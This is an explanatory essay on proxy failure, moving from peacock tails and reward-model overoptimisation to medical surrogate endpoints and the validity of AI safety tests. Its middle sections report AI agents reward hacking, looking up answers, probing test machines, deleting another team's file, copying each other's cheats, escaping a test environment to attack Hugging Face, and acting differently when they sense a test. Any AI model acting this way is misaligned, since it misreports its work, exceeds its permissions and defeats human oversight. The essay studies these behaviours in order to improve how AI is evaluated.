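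Their example from evolution involves no intention to cheat. A large tail may once have been a good sign of a healthy male, so peahens that preferred large tails had healthier offspring. The preference then favoured any male with a larger tail, healthy or not. Braganza explains in an interview, University of Bonn's *What do peacock’s feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), that tails grew until the harm to survival outweighed the advantage in attracting mates. Dopamine signals help an animal learn what is worth pursuing, and an addictive drug can trigger these signals without providing anything the animal needs.

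The peacock also shows that the process has a limit, because a bird with too large a tail dies. Braganza describes competition between firms as a similar limit. A company whose internal targets lead it to make useless products will lose customers, so its managers have to watch for the problem. But he adds that profit is itself a proxy for welfare, and competition does not stop firms from pursuing profit in ways that damage the environment.

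An organisation can respond by adding a second proxy for whatever the first one has undermined, then a third, and so on. This "proxy treadmill" takes time and money. Braganza recalls that his father, who worked in a hospital, saw the number of administrators grow relative to medical staff. Braganza cites the historian Jerry Muller, who thinks organisations should at some point measure less and rely more on people's motivation to do their jobs. Holmström and Milgrom's model supports that advice if such motivation exists.

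One commentary published with the paper, *Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science* (Higgins, Gillett and colleagues, 2024), points out a trade-off between how easy a proxy is to read and how faithfully it represents the goal. A simple proxy may therefore be a poor one before anybody optimises it. Another, *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024), puts more weight on variety, because a population that pursues many proxies is less exposed to the faults of any one.

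It is also unclear whose goal evolution serves. People in a school want children to learn, but nobody wants peacocks to be healthy in the same way. "Fitness" is a standard that biologists apply, and peahens that choose males with large tails aren't failing at anything they set out to do. Braganza called the findings "pretty solid" but said the next step was to see whether the mathematical models from different disciplines could be unified. Without a unified model, the comparison can help identify where problems might occur, but it can't predict how severe they will be.

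### Reward models and the rise and fall of the true score

Researchers have measured the whole course of a Goodhart effect in AI systems. Human ratings are too expensive to collect in the numbers this requires, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a model in place of human raters. This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and its score counted as the true goal. It marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers held back a tenth of these comparisons as a check and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, which served as the proxies.

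They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, repeated training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers measured optimisation pressure by KL divergence, the model's drift from its original behaviour. For best-of-*n* it is

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

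in units called nats. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers comes to 5.9 nats, and the best of 60,000 to 10.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With *d* = √KL, the curves that fitted the gold score were

best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*).

Here *α* determines how quickly the true score improves at first, and *β* how quickly that improvement slows and then reverses as optimisation continues. The first curve peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*. If *α* were 1 and *β* were 0.2, the peak would be at *d* = 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from about 200 billion would erase the whole gain. The second curve bends more gently but has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right for very small amounts of training.

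The three researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. OpenAI, where they worked, also reported that on tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective started to fall.

Larger proxies had a smaller *β*, so the gold score took longer to fall. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger language model started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but, surprisingly, its gold score peaked after about the same amount of drift. A penalty on drift didn't help, because it only made training settle earlier, much like stopping it early. Gao and colleagues warned that this last result might depend on their training settings.

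They matched the two numbers to different kinds of Goodhart effect. Independent normal noise, as in the earlier additive model, could slow the gold score's rise but not make it fall. They attributed the fall mainly to extremal effects. For instance, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a proxy may learn to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in that data.

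The main limitation is that the gold standard was a model. A human rater may choose an answer that merely looks right, and Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Their experiment can't detect such mistakes, because it treated the gold model's scores as correct by definition. The gold model and the proxies were also built on the same family of language models and may have shared errors that human raters would have noticed.

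### Why the true reward turns downward

Karwowski and colleagues explain the same rise and fall geometrically. They describe a program's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving less weight to later actions. Each possible behaviour is then a point in a shape with flat sides, and each reward is a direction in which the program can move.

Suppose there are only two quantities, *x* and *y*, which can't be negative and can't add up to more than 10. The proxy reward is 2*x* + *y* and the true reward is *x* + 2*y*. Starting from (2, 2), training moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest:

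| Point | *x* | *y* | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Reaches the limit | 6 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

Both rewards rise until the program reaches the limit. It can then go no further in the same direction, so it moves along the limit, giving up *y* to get more *x*. This still raises the proxy but lowers the true reward.

The early-stopping rule from the previous section depends on the angle *θ* between the two rewards, which is 37 degrees here. The proxy rises by 2.24 for each unit of distance before the limit and by 0.71 along the edge. The rule's threshold is sin(37°) × 2.24, or about 1.34. The rise along the edge is below that, so training stops at (6, 4), where the true reward is highest. If someone knew that the angle was below 18 degrees, the rule would let training continue, because no true reward that close to the proxy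 would decrease along this edge.

In a realistic problem, the path runs into many edges. The proxy rises more slowly after each turn, which leaves more room for the true reward to fall, so harder optimisation is riskier. The rule lost so much reward in the experiments because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the allowed angle would decline, even though most of the others would still be rising. Applying it to a large system would be difficult, because developers would have to estimate how often the system takes each action. Karwowski and colleagues say this may take substantial resources and produce imprecise estimates.

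### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clear formula for the effect of collecting more ratings. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted drift in nats, the improvement in the true score grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log *M*, *K*).

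The model's drift or the information in the ratings, whichever is smaller, sets the limit. A model that drifts only a little can't make full use of that information. After a lot of drift, there is nothing more to learn from the ratings, and further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

The proof treats training as a choice among many possible answers whose true scores follow a normal distribution. Someone who has seen *M* comparisons knows something about at most 2*M* answers, and the highest score among that many grows only as the square root of log *M*. Noisy comparisons don't change the form of the result. The recommended drift is about log(*pM*), where *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. If one in a thousand is relevant, the recommended drift after 300,000 comparisons is about 5.7 nats, and doubling the number of comparisons adds only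 0.7.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results and fitted better than the alternatives. It implies that doubling an improvement limited by the data would require quadrupling log *M*, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. Collecting more ratings of the same kind is therefore a slow way to make stronger optimisation safe. The proof assumes that each answer's true score is independent of every other's, but in practice a rating of one answer often helps predict the scores of similar ones. The tests also used a model as the gold standard.

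### Cheating by AI agents

Gao and colleagues did not expect to see adversarial effects in 2022, because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy. They warned that their formulas might break down once models could. Current AI agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools, can often do this. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets a good score without doing the task properly.

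AI agents differ widely in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures each model's cheating rate, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%. At the other end, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, as Faisal reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

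Other Google models did much better, with 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, so training capable agents doesn't seem to make frequent cheating unavoidable. But the ranking gives developers a new target. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which makes it harder to train a model on them directly.

Models that rarely cheat on ordinary tasks may cheat more often on tasks that are hard to solve honestly. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges and checked how they solved them. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the challenges but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes were not evidence of skill. The models cheated by looking up published solutions or reading the answer from the computers that ran the test.

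The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure, reduced the share of the agents' attempts that involved cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own computers, much as a worker's effort shifts when an employer changes what earns a bonus. Kouremetis also found that four models cheated more under stricter instructions, but those increases may be due to chance because each model attempted each challenge only once under each set of instructions.

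All five leading models in cybersecurity tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also cheated without being prompted to, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI counted an action as cheating if it went beyond the agreed scope of a task or broke an explicit rule. When testers asked the models about it afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Another AI model searched the records for violations and probably missed some, so AISI treats its figures as minimums.

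AI agents can also pick up cheating from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated before seeing anyone else's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. The instructions resemble the Texarkana contractors' defence that the agreed goal was a higher score on one test.

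Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labeled as rejected, so rejecting it gave little protection. The cheating also carried over to new tasks. On a new problem with no teammates' work to see, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. Vaid's findings are a reason to hide cheats from agents as well as keep them out of the final results.

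Agents can also break out of a test. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unapproved message board.

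### Recognising a test

An agent that can tell a test from ordinary use could behave well only during the test. AISI uses "evaluation awareness" to mean that a model recognises when it is being evaluated and changes its behaviour as a result. However, a model may suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour.

In 2025 Fortune reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had objected during a test, telling its testers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." The test checked whether the model would flatter people's political views, and the testers admitted that it was "somewhat clumsy". A clumsy test is easy to recognise, so one could have blamed the testers for the model noticing it.

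Awareness of being tested has since become much more common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of the findings by the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. The institute also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

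Because the model suspected a test in 96% of runs, the testers have few other runs for comparison and can't easily tell whether suspicion improved its behavior. If the figure had been 5%, they could have set those runs aside and looked at the rest. Researchers can instead make tests more realistic, and AISI has built a tool that imitates the conditions in which people use a model.

### Training a system on its own alignment test

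Suppose a developer has a test that distinguishes fairly well between safe and unsafe AI systems. The developer can keep the test out of training and discard any system that fails, or can train systems to pass it.

The usual argument against training AI systems on a safety test is that it makes the test uninformative. A system can learn to pass either by becoming safer or by learning what the test checks for, and once every system passes, developers can't use the result to tell which happened. The argument in favour is that developers want safe systems more than informative tests. For example, training early on a test that rewards honesty may make a system more honest, and a developer who saves the test for the end gives up that benefit.

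Bayes' theorem shows what the choice depends on:

odds of safety after passing = odds of safety before × *P*(pass if safe) ÷ *P*(pass if unsafe).

Suppose half of all training runs produce a safe system, and that 90% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones pass the test. If the developer keeps the test out of training, a system that passes has a 90% chance of being safe, and the developer needs two runs on average to get a system that passes. If training on the test makes every system pass, passing gives no information about safety, and a system's chance of being safe is the share of runs that produce safe systems. Compared with the 90% from the untouched test, the developer is worse off if training has raised that share from 50% to 80%, but better off if it has raised it to 95%.

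Neither rule is always right, but wrongly training on the test is the harder error to notice. A developer who trains on the test sees every system pass, whether 95% or 50% of them are safe, and would need a different test to tell these cases apart. A developer who keeps the test out of training can at least see how many systems fail.

The case for training on the test is stronger when safe systems are rare and runs are expensive. If only 5% of runs produce a safe system, a pass on the untouched test raises the chance of safety to just 32%, and the developer needs about seven runs to get a pass. Training on the test would then be the better choice if it raised the share of safe systems to 40%, and it would take a single run. A developer who can afford only one run has little use for a test that can only reject the resulting system.

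Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents, including one involving its model Claude Mythos 5, and found that the biased reasoning the model had shown there was becoming less common in its later models. It suspects that new training environments, including some for alignment, caused the decline. If so, training on something close to the goal can work. But Anthropic's audits before release had not detected misalignment this severe, so a system can pass a developer's tests and still have a serious fault.

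A developer can train on some tests and reserve others, but the reserved tests soon influence development too. Discarding systems that fail them is a form of selection, and so is changing the training method after a bad result. The training runs also aren't independent, because the same people usually design them in much the same way. A developer who has discarded six systems before a seventh passes has reason to suspect that safe systems are rare. If they are, the probability that the seventh is safe is much closer to 32% than to 90%.

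## How to check that a test measures the goal

To know what passing a safety test means, a developer has to know how often safe systems pass it and how often unsafe ones do. The earlier example assumed rates of 90% and 10%. To find the real rates, the developer would need some other way of telling which systems are safe. Checking any proxy requires a second source of information like this.

### Evidence of construct validity

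*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026), a critique of tests for AI agents, describes the kinds of evidence that measurement specialists look for. A driving test can illustrate them. Content validity is how fully a test covers the goal, and a test held only in daylight on quiet roads leaves out much of driving. Convergent validity is agreement with related measures, so people who do well should also tend to get high ratings from instructors who have taught them for months. Discriminant validity is the absence of a link with things the test isn't supposed to measure. If results depend heavily on candidates' vocabulary, the test may be measuring whether they understand the instructions. Predictive validity is a link with later outcomes, so people who barely pass should go on to have more accidents than people who pass easily.

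Any one of these can mislead. Instructors and examiners may share a mistaken idea of good driving, and people who pass easily may have fewer accidents because they drive less. Consistent marking doesn't show that a test measures the goal either. Caban cites an AI benchmark in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. Judges applying the scoring rule could have agreed on every one of those passes.

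Before collecting any evidence that a test is valid, someone has to decide what counts as meeting its goal. Most people agree that good drivers avoid accidents, but they agree much less about what makes a society better off or an AI system safe.

Suppose a chatbot refuses to discuss suicide with a teenager. A tester who thinks a safe chatbot avoids giving dangerous advice counts the refusal as a success, while a second tester, who thinks a safe chatbot helps people in distress, counts it as a failure. They will want different questions in the test and will expect its results to agree with different measures. A more capable chatbot probably recognises distress more often, so the second tester would expect safety scores to rise with general ability. The first might see the same correlation as a sign that the test measures ability instead of safety. To check the test's predictions, the first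 would look for cases of dangerous advice and the second would find out whether teenagers got help.

People disagree just as much about what welfare means. Someone who equates it with surplus would compare a market's efficiency score with total profits, while someone who cares most about the poorest traders would compare the score with those traders' incomes. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) recommends that test designers state whose values they used to define harm. If groups consistently disagree about how harmful something is, averaging their ratings hides the designer's choice between them.

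### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have an easier starting point, because nearly all patients want to stay alive and deaths are easy to count. But deaths may take years, so trials often use a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measurement or physical sign that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive.

*Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes a trial of a drug to prevent prostate cancer. The researchers might have needed more than 50,000 men to detect an effect on symptoms or deaths. They needed only about a third as many because they looked for cancer in biopsies instead. But about 30% of men over 50 have prostate cancer without symptoms, and fewer than 3% develop a fatal form. So the drug could reduce the number of positive biopsies without saving any lives.

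In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a standard for surrogates. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of a multiple sclerosis drug, lists the conditions that researchers use to apply it:

1. The treatment improves the outcome that matters to patients.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the outcome are correlated.
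4. Among patients with the same surrogate result, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

The fourth condition means that

*P*(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = *P*(outcome | surrogate).

Suppose half of a group of heart patients have frequent irregular heartbeats, and 8% of them die within a year, compared with 2% of the others. Without treatment, 5% of the whole group die. A drug then stops the irregular beats in everyone. What happens next depends on why the beats and the deaths were correlated, and on what else the drug does:

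| What the drug does | Deaths, whole group untreated | Deaths, whole group treated | Deaths among untreated patients with few irregular beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the cause of the extra deaths | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Removes only a symptom of a damaged heart | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Removes the cause, but kills another 5% | 5% | 7% | 2% |

After treatment, everyone has few irregular beats, so the fourth condition requires the last two columns to match, which they do only in the first row. Yet all three rows have the same correlation among untreated patients and the same improvement in the surrogate from the drug. As Fleming and DeMets argue, correlating with an outcome is not enough to make a measure a valid surrogate for it.

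Researchers usually test the fourth condition by adjusting for the surrogate and checking whether the treatment still has a statistically significant effect. A surrogate can pass this test merely because the trial is too small to detect an effect. But taken literally, the condition requires the surrogate to account for everything the treatment does, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, suggests that Prentice's definition may have made researchers too pessimistic about finding good surrogates. Researchers can apply any such standard only if some trials also measure the real outcome.

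### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many irregular beats were more likely to die suddenly. Fleming and DeMets reported that the risk of cardiac death rose almost fourfold. It seemed reasonable to expect drugs that suppressed the beats to save lives. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, for patients whose irregular beats were life-threatening or caused severe symptoms. By April 1989 about 200,000 people were taking them, most of whom probably had milder conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Heart Drugs Are Withdrawn After Death Rate Rises*.

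The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs helped heart attack survivors live longer. Researchers checked that the drugs suppressed each patient's irregular beats before randomly assigning patients to a drug or a placebo, so the surrogate had already improved in everyone who went on to take a drug. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%) (NEJM Journal Watch, *Final report CAST study*, 1991). Irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to control, killed 43 people on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

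An independent safety board had reviewed the early results and recommended stopping both drugs. The chairman of the trial's steering committee said he was "truly stunned and shocked".

Irregular beats were still a real warning sign in untreated patients, and nobody had manipulated the measurements. But treatment that reduced the irregular beats shortened patients' lives, so this was a case of proxy failure. It was also a causal Goodhart effect, because the harm came from treating the sign.

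Regulators acted before the final results were in. In April 1989 federal health officials recommended limiting both drugs to patients with life-threatening irregular rhythms, and the FDA changed the drugs' labels. That October an FDA advisory committee voted seven to three to apply the same restriction to two other drugs, indecainide and propafenone, according to the Pink Sheet's *Lilly Decabid and Knoll Rythmol Use Should Be Limited to Lifethreatening Arrhythmias*.

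Doctors can also generalise too far from a failed surrogate. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts the official warning against giving flecainide to heart attack survivors with weakened hearts. But it argues that doctors also avoided the drug in patients with quite different heart conditions, whom the trial did not study.

### A surrogate that held up

Blood pressure has a better record, at least with some treatments. In a trial in older people, a programme based on low doses of diuretics, which make the body shed water and salt, lowered blood pressure, improved survival and reduced heart attacks and strokes. An earlier programme for people with mildly raised blood pressure, which also started with diuretics, had cut total deaths by 17%. Fleming and DeMets concluded that blood pressure appeared to be a reliable surrogate when the treatment was low-dose diuretics.

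They did not extend this to every drug that lowers blood pressure, and the evidence on cholesterol shows why. They cite an analysis of 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol by an average of 10%. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths rose by 1%. A later trial of one drug, simvastatin, lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. A doctor could not have told from the drop in cholesterol alone whether either treatment would save lives.

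Evidence for a surrogate is therefore about a particular kind of treatment as well as a measurement. For this reason, the FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* leaves out surrogates that once supported early approval if later trials did not show the expected benefit.

### What AI safety benchmarks cover

AI developers have no equivalent of a death count to compare with their safety scores. To see how designers cope with this, Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They classified each one by the risks it tested for, how it expressed the amount of risk, and how it connected its scores to the real world.

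Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) tested only for familiar risks, using prepared triggers such as a fixed list of harmful requests. Another 33 searched for new ways to set off a familiar problem. Five dealt with problems that machine learning researchers know well but rarely treat as safety issues, and two looked for behaviour that no one had foreseen. About 68% of the benchmarks used single exchanges, although many people use AI systems for long conversations or tasks.

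Yu and colleagues also found that 79% of the benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on pass rates. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for their scale. Two benchmarks could therefore report the same 5% failure rate even if one system's failures were rude replies and the other's were instructions for making a weapon.

A list of known tricks for getting past a chatbot's safeguards may be a good test of resistance to those tricks, but it is a mistake to read the score as a measure of safety in general. Only 34% of the benchmarks listed the risks they left out. Yu and colleagues treat their counts as indicative because they classified the benchmarks by hand.

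One of their proposals is to adjust scores for how often each kind of request occurs in real use:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests.

Suppose a system refuses 95% of the harmful requests in each of two test categories. If the first category makes up 1 in 1,000 real requests and the second makes up 1 in 100,000, then out of every million real requests, the system will answer about 50 harmful ones in the first category and 0.5 in the second. This assumes that real requests are as easy to refuse as those in the test, and it doesn't account for how much harm each answer does.

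Yu and colleagues also built a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health. In conversations about suicide attempts, they estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The same share of both models' answers, 12.5%, fell below the threshold for a good response. Whether the harm estimate is a valid basis for a decision depends on the decision. A health department deciding where to act first would want the estimate of total harm, but a parent choosing a chatbot would learn more from the quality of the answers.

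### Asking a model what it would do

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask a language model how it would act. One tells the model it is a babysitter and has it choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers poorly predict what the same model will do as an agent, when software gives it tools, memory and a continuing task.

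One paper compares answering a questionnaire with working as an agent, drawing on other researchers' findings rather than a new experiment. A questionnaire might tell a model that the company is about to replace it and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. A working agent might find the same news in an email, among lunch plans and a fire safety policy, with no list of options. It could also do harm through a series of steps that each look innocent. Models often change their answers when a tester rewords a question without changing its meaning, so some of those answers must be wrong predictions of behaviour.

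The most relevant findings compare chat and action directly. Models that usually refuse harmful requests in conversation often carry them out as agents. In another experiment, after researchers trained a misaligned model further with standard methods based on human ratings, it behaved well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. Other findings in the paper are less relevant. For example, software that helped a model plan raised its success at a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. This shows that the software changes what a model can do, but not that questionnaires fail to reveal which models are more dangerous.

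Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that the question is still open. One way to settle it would be to give many models both a questionnaire and realistic tasks, and see whether the models with worse answers also behave worse. If they did, questionnaires could be useful for comparing models even though no model's answers accurately described its behaviour. Questionnaires may also be valid for narrow risks in ordinary chat, where the answer is the behaviour being tested.

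Their main suggestion is to try safety tests on models with known faults. For example, researchers can deliberately train a model to deceive people and see whether a test detects it. Suppose a test flags 18 out of 20 deceptive models and 2 out of 20 honest ones. The developer can then estimate that roughly 10% of unsafe systems and 90% of safe ones pass, and use these figures in the calculation with Bayes' theorem. But a fault that researchers introduced may be easier to find than one that arose unnoticed, and a model that recognises the test may hide its fault.

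### Grading the evidence on loss of control

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) assessed 19 studies of properties that could help an AI system escape human control. These included strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication (the ability to make and maintain copies of itself). Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 assessments in all.

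Three of the researchers independently rated each piece of evidence for construct validity, content validity and external validity, which is how well a result carries over outside the experiment. They chose from "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and the majority decided each rating. A single "insufficient" rating made the evidence speculative. Otherwise, the evidence was strong if most of its ratings were "reasonable" and weak if most were "proceed with caution".

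Six of the eight properties were judged "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence and doesn't mean that the properties are improbable. The evidence on autonomous replication was speculative because the only two studies pointed in opposite directions. Situational awareness, a model's ability to know and use facts about itself and its circumstances, was judged "weakly implausible". External validity was not rated "reasonable" in any of the 25 assessments.

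The verdicts depend on how strict the raters are. Uuk and colleagues found that a stricter rater might have judged six of the eight properties speculative. The verdicts cover only systems available up to mid-2025. Awareness of being tested has become much more common since then, so the verdict on situational awareness is probably out of date.

The reviewers left out criterion validity, the comparison of a test with an established measure of the same thing, because no such measure exists for these properties. Creating one would be difficult because, while researchers can count the deaths in a drug trial, they would have to give an AI system a real opportunity to escape to find out for certain whether it would. Uuk and colleagues think that responsible research may never achieve high external validity for the most dangerous properties. Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face provide some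 independent evidence, but only after the harm has begun, and a successful deception might never be discovered.

### Why divergence requires a second measure

When a developer trains a system on a safety test, a rising score on that test can't show whether the system has become safer. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, describes the problem as a mismatch between a proxy and an "independently measured target". It also warns against diagnosing a particular kind of Goodhart effect from its symptoms without evidence of the mechanism.

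In the clearest cases from other fields, researchers had a second measure. In Kenya, they set extra exams that did not count toward teachers' prizes. In the arrhythmia trial, researchers counted deaths. Without that count, both drugs would have looked like a complete success.

A second measure used to check a test must not share the test's faults. Two questionnaires may agree because both reward a model for recognising the approved answer. The second measure also has to be a valid measure of the goal. For a goal like welfare or safety, it will usually be another proxy, so a tester can look for proxies with different weaknesses. If a questionnaire, a realistic agent task and a record of incidents all rank the same system as the most dangerous, one explanation is that the system is the most dangerous. If the rankings differ, at least one of the measures is unreliable, though the tester doesn't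 yet know which.

### The case for imperfect proxies

These requirements could lead people to reject every available measure and make decisions using unchecked judgement instead, which can be badly wrong. Many doctors believed that suppressing irregular heartbeats would save heart attack survivors, and it took a placebo-controlled trial to show that they were mistaken. A single doctor would have struggled to notice, because some survivors die whatever treatment they receive.

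An explicit proxy at least leaves a record that other people can compare with later results. Waiting for a better measure also has a cost. Suppose a trial that counts deaths will take four more years, and a new drug has improved a surrogate. If the surrogate is right, the drug will prevent 300 deaths a year, and if it is wrong, the drug will cause 200. With a probability *p* that the surrogate is right, approving the drug now will save an average of

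300*p* − 200(1 − *p*)

lives a year. This is positive whenever *p* is above 0.4. A surrogate with a 60% chance of being right would save 100 lives a year on average, or 400 before the trial ended.

In the Federal Register (1992), the FDA adopted a version of this reasoning. It cited the arrhythmia trial as a reason for caution about surrogates, but still let companies use less established ones for drugs against serious or life-threatening illnesses. The surrogate had to be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, and the drug had to improve on existing treatments. Companies also had to complete trials that measured the benefit itself, and the FDA could quickly withdraw a drug if those trials failed to show one.

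The argument depends on the follow-up. If no one completed the trial in the example, a harmful drug could kill 200 people a year indefinitely. A proxy can also be worse than no measure if it makes people more confident than they should be. The argument is therefore strongest where people can reverse a decision and will find out if it was wrong. It supports using an imperfect test to decide which AI systems need closer examination, but gives much less support to releasing a system because it passed if that system could do irreversible harm.

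### A procedure, applied to a laboratory market

Suppose a fishing port wants to replace bargaining on the quay with a double auction. In a laboratory comparison, volunteers achieved 95% efficiency in the auction and 85% when bargaining in pairs. The port could take the following steps before relying on this result.

1. Write down the goal, who chose it and what decision depends on the test. After consulting crews and buyers, the port's council decides that it wants larger total gains from trade, a decent living for the crews of small boats, and fish stocks that last. It must choose between bargaining and the auction.

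2. List the parts of the goal that the test covers. Efficiency covers only the total gains. The experimenter can assign some sellers the costs of small boats and report their profits separately. To include fish stocks, the experimenter would need an estimate of the damage from each extra catch, which marine biologists would have to supply.

3. Try the test on cases with known answers, such as the earlier market with smoke, which scored 100% although its trades did more harm than good. The port therefore shouldn't treat efficiency as a measure of overall welfare if the auction might encourage overfishing.

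4. Compare the score with related and unrelated measures. One might expect efficient markets to have steady prices, but in the online classroom markets the two were almost unrelated during the first three periods. Steady prices on the quay would therefore be weak evidence that the auction was efficient.

5. Make the proposed change on a small scale and measure what people care about. For one season, the port could hold auctions on randomly chosen days and allow bargaining on the others. It can't calculate efficiency outside the laboratory, but it can record how much fish spoils unsold, how much buyers resell to one another the same day, and what each crew earns. It should also record which boats come in on which days, since crews may avoid the auction.

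6. Keep at least one measure out of the incentives, and check again once they have had time to work. If the port pays the auctioneer according to the amount sold, the auctioneer has a reason to favour large boats with big catches. Crews' earnings, taken from tax records that don't affect the auctioneer's pay, could reveal this. The port needs figures from before the auction began as well as after.

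7. Decide in advance what result would reverse the decision. The council might agree to return to bargaining if small boats' earnings fall by more than a tenth compared with bargaining days.

Suppose that on auction days less fish spoils and buyers resell less, but small boats earn 6% less. Then the laboratory score correctly predicted that the auction would match fish to buyers better, and the loss to small boats is within the limit the council set. Fish stocks may take years to respond, so the council can learn little about them from the season and would have to keep counting them if it adopted the auction.
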